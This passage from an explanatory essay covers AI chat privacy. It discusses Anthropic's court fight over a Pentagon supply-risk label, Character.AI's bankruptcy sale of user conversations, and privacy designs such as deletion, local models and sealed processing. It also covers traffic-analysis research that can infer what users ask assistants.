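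Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in her August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond. She thought the department's decision to keep negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, people expected the government to appeal.

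But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic on September 25 in a case under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed that majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable and that the government did not trust the vendor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had considered the same point and noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than other models. The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

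Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling has not brought Claude back. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official as saying the company was still a designated risk for the department and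 its contractors.

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. He said the agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance and that the department already "reflects" this prohibition in law and policy. Gates reports that at least 1.5 million people stopped using ChatGPT in protest and that Altman was revising the deal within days. OpenAI then published wording that rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers.

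OpenAI's limit is worded similarly to the one Anthropic lost its contract over, but it refers to existing law and covers only intentional surveillance. An agency could therefore argue that the terms allow a programme that targets foreigners but also collects a great deal about Americans. Anthropic wanted a limit that would also apply to surveillance the law did not address.

Neither company's clause would be easy to enforce. Lin describes Anthropic's usage policy for the department as a "purely contractual limit", because the company had no technical means to enforce it and no direct view of how the department used Claude. The national security version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an analyst had used it to sort Americans by their politics, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports. Such a contract also covers only one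 supplier, so a customer that finds it inconvenient can switch to another company or to a model that anyone can download.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists, friends or lovers, and by October 2026 the company had millions of intimate conversations. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12 and asked to sell substantially all its assets free of earlier claims.

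The assets included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale also covered IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

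Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale contract, filed on November 16, required a court order transferring users' chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and users' consent expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards. The states that opposed the sale complained that the buyer would not even have to honour a user's request to delete data, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

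Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and a judge has approved the sale. The judge must also find that nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws. Most companies now avoid this restriction by stating in their policies that data will pass to a buyer. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). California's attorney general replied that the company had promised users it would not sell their data. Policies often contain both a promise not to sell data and a clause allowing its transfer to a buyer, and few users read far enough to find the clause.

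The judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office appointed one, Lucy Thomson, on November 18, less than two weeks before the auction. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should have paused the sale to find out how the company had obtained its data. Jones also points out that deleting a chat does not remove it from a model already trained on it. In earlier cases about children's data and face recognition, the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy the models as well as the data.

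Forty-two attorneys general, from the District of Columbia and states run by both parties, objected to the sale, and the terms had changed by the time the auction ended. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai reported that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive the accounts of users under 18. The company denied that it was selling to a data buyer and said the chats would move with the app so that people could keep using their accounts. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

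The company's explanation is plausible, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But the buyer made its commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" in a press statement, which is much weaker than a condition in the court's order. Children who gave a false age may also be among the adults, unless the company detected them. The price was also low. Even if the entire $32 million had been for the chats of the 18.9 million remaining American accounts, and none of it for the brand or the models, it would have come to about $1.70 per account.

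A bankruptcy does not necessarily cancel a user's other rights. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide from the law firm Spencer Fane, warns buyers that a sale may not override the GDPR or California's privacy law. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is more pessimistic, and in EPIC's *AI Weekly* she compares bankruptcy to a free exit from all privacy obligations. The exclusion of minors suggests that the actual level of protection is somewhere between these two views. The original contract offered users almost no protection, and they gained some after public officials with lawyers objected. The collapse of a smaller company might not attract that attention.

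### Keeping less

Deleting conversations limits misuse because a company cannot hand over, sell or misuse records it no longer has. If someone used an assistant steadily for three years and the company deleted every chat after 30 days, a court order or a sale would expose less than 3 percent of what they had written.

For this to work, the company has to delete everything that came from the chat, including backups, memory notes and any score or label a program attached to her account. It also has to be free to delete. A judge can suspend deletion for almost everyone at once, as the preservation order in the *New York Times* case showed, and police can ask for one user's data to be frozen. The company can also decide to lengthen the retention period, though it cannot recover data it has already destroyed.

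Short retention also deprives users of records they may need later. If chats are deleted after a month, Ruth cannot look up in December how she solved a payroll problem in June. A company could instead store such records on her own device, or let her mark the few she wants to save.

### Running the model at home

Ruth could avoid the provider entirely by downloading a model, which is a very large file of numbers, and running it on her own computer. The computer turns her question into numbers, combines them with those in the file, and produces the reply a word or part of a word at a time. It can do this without an internet connection.

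Memory is the main limit on running a model at home. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes. The best models that people can run at home are therefore weaker than the ones companies run in data centres, and Ruth would notice the difference most on hard questions about medicine or employment law.

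No court could obtain these conversations from the company that made the model, and nobody could buy them if the company went bankrupt. But the program Ruth uses to chat may save a history on her disk, where the police, a thief or a relative could find it. If the model searches the web for her, the search engine receives the query. Monitoring software on the hospital's laptop could also record the conversations.

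### Processing in sealed hardware

Engineers can run a large model in a data centre without letting the data centre's owner read the conversation. They use processors that encrypt the program's memory and isolate it from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment.

On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode of this kind for conversations with its assistant. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise". Apple has a fair claim to have been earlier, since it has used a comparable system for some of its AI features since 2024. Meta had published the design of its system, Private Processing, in 2025. A message passes through it roughly like this:

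1. The phone obtains an anonymous pass, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user but not which one.
2. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, so that Meta does not see the phone's IP address.
3. The sealed machine sends back a report, signed with a key built into its processor, that contains a fingerprint of the software it is running.
4. The phone compares this fingerprint with a public list of approved software, and stops if it finds no match.
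5. If they match, the phone encrypts the message with a key that only it and the sealed machine share.
6. The machine decrypts the message inside the walled-off area, runs the model, encrypts the reply and sends it back. It does not keep the conversation afterwards.

The report in the third step is the most important part, because without it Meta could promise that a machine was sealed while running ordinary software that copied every message. To spy despite the report, Meta would have to publish the fingerprint of the spying software, which outside researchers might notice, or defeat the processor's own security.

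Users still have to trust several parties. The companies that make the processors could leak or misuse the signing keys. The relay's operator could help Meta link requests to people. A fingerprint shows only that the code is the approved version, so researchers have to check that each approved version is harmless. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app, which displays the conversation in readable form on the phone. A malicious update could copy the conversation there, before the first of the six steps.

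Machines of this type are also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from them using a device costing under $1,000, inserted between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the hardware, so users are better protected from remote hackers than from the company that owns the building.

| Design | What a court order to the company could produce | What a buyer would receive | What the user must trust |
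|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after 30 days | The last month of chats, and anything on legal hold | The same | That the company really deletes |
| Model on the user's own computer | No chats | No chats | The computer and the software on it |
| Sealed processing | Account details, but no readable chats | The same, and control of future versions | The chip makers, the relay, the code and the app |

A government that cannot obtain the chats may press the company to weaken the design instead. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. Meta or a new owner could also discontinue a sealed mode. In each case, past conversations would remain safe if the system had worked as described, whereas breaking a promise or changing a policy can expose past conversations as well as future ones.

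### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides a message's content but not its timing or size. An internet provider, a government that taps its cables, or the hospital that runs Ruth's office network can record both.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal when people use AI agents. An agent that draws a picture sends a short text, pauses, then transmits a large burst of data. An agent that searches for research papers produces a different pattern. The researchers triggered the typical behaviour of 50 agents, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained a classifier on it. The classifier identified the right agent 86.7 percent of the time.

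They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used, since a doctor is more likely than a programmer to consult a diagnostic agent. They divided occupations into 12 groups and had the system guess three. For simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of AI, the guesses included the right group 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guesses. The rate fell to 58.9 percent when they included all occupations. In a test based on the preferences of 49 real people, it was 69.1 percent. The researchers list political orientation among the traits at risk, but they did not try to infer it, and inferring an occupational group is very different from inferring an opinion.

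Microsoft researchers showed in November 2025 that an observer can sometimes detect the subject of an ordinary text conversation with an assistant. Zhang and colleagues had thought that such conversations leak little beyond their length and frequency. The attack, called Whisper Leak, works because assistants usually send a reply in small pieces as they write it, and the sizes and timing of the pieces depend on the words. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions, and succeeded with most of the 28 models they tested. They projected that even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject, an observer could flag some of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 of the models, but would miss at least half of the conversations on the subject.

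A state could train such a classifier on questions about protests, but it would have to choose the subject in advance, and it would learn only that someone had asked about a march, not what they thought of it. Several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, responded by adding random text of varying length to their replies, which makes the pattern harder to recognise but uses slightly more data. Sealed processing alone does not solve this problem, because the encrypted pieces still have to travel to the phone.

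### What a provider cannot see

A provider can't detect that a user is planning a murder if it can't read the conversation. In a sealed mode, OpenAI's staff would never have seen the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages, so they would have had nothing to report. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* notes that this problem reopens the long argument over encrypted messaging, except that the provider now supplies one side of the conversation.

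That difference gives a sealed assistant some abilities that an encrypted phone line lacks. The model can read the message, so it can refuse to help plan an attack, urge a suicidal person to call a helpline, or offer to contact someone the user has chosen. It can do this inside the walled-off area without telling the company. These responses may help a person in despair, but they are unlikely to stop someone who has made up their mind and closes the app.

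Engineers could also let the sealed software alert the company when it detects a serious threat. This would restore some of the lost protection, and because the software has a public fingerprint, outsiders could check that it looked only for a short list of dangers. A company could not secretly add union activity to the list, as it could with software on its own servers, but a government could order it to do so openly. A novelist flagged by mistake would also have no way to stop the alert. Apple announced a related plan in 2021, to check photos on people's phones for child abuse material, and abandoned it after critics warned that governments would demand a longer list.

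Sealed systems would protect Ruth, but they would also hide people who use assistants to spy on others, such as the officials OpenAI and Anthropic caught by reading what they typed. Anthropic already could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

Ruth asks a few questions a day by hand, while an agency that profiles thousands of people sends a constant stream of requests from its own software. A company could therefore offer sealed conversations to individuals in its app and still review large automated accounts, where most mass surveillance would have to take place. An official could evade review by spreading the work over many personal accounts, but this would take more staff and give the company more chances to notice, even if the company could see only the number of requests.
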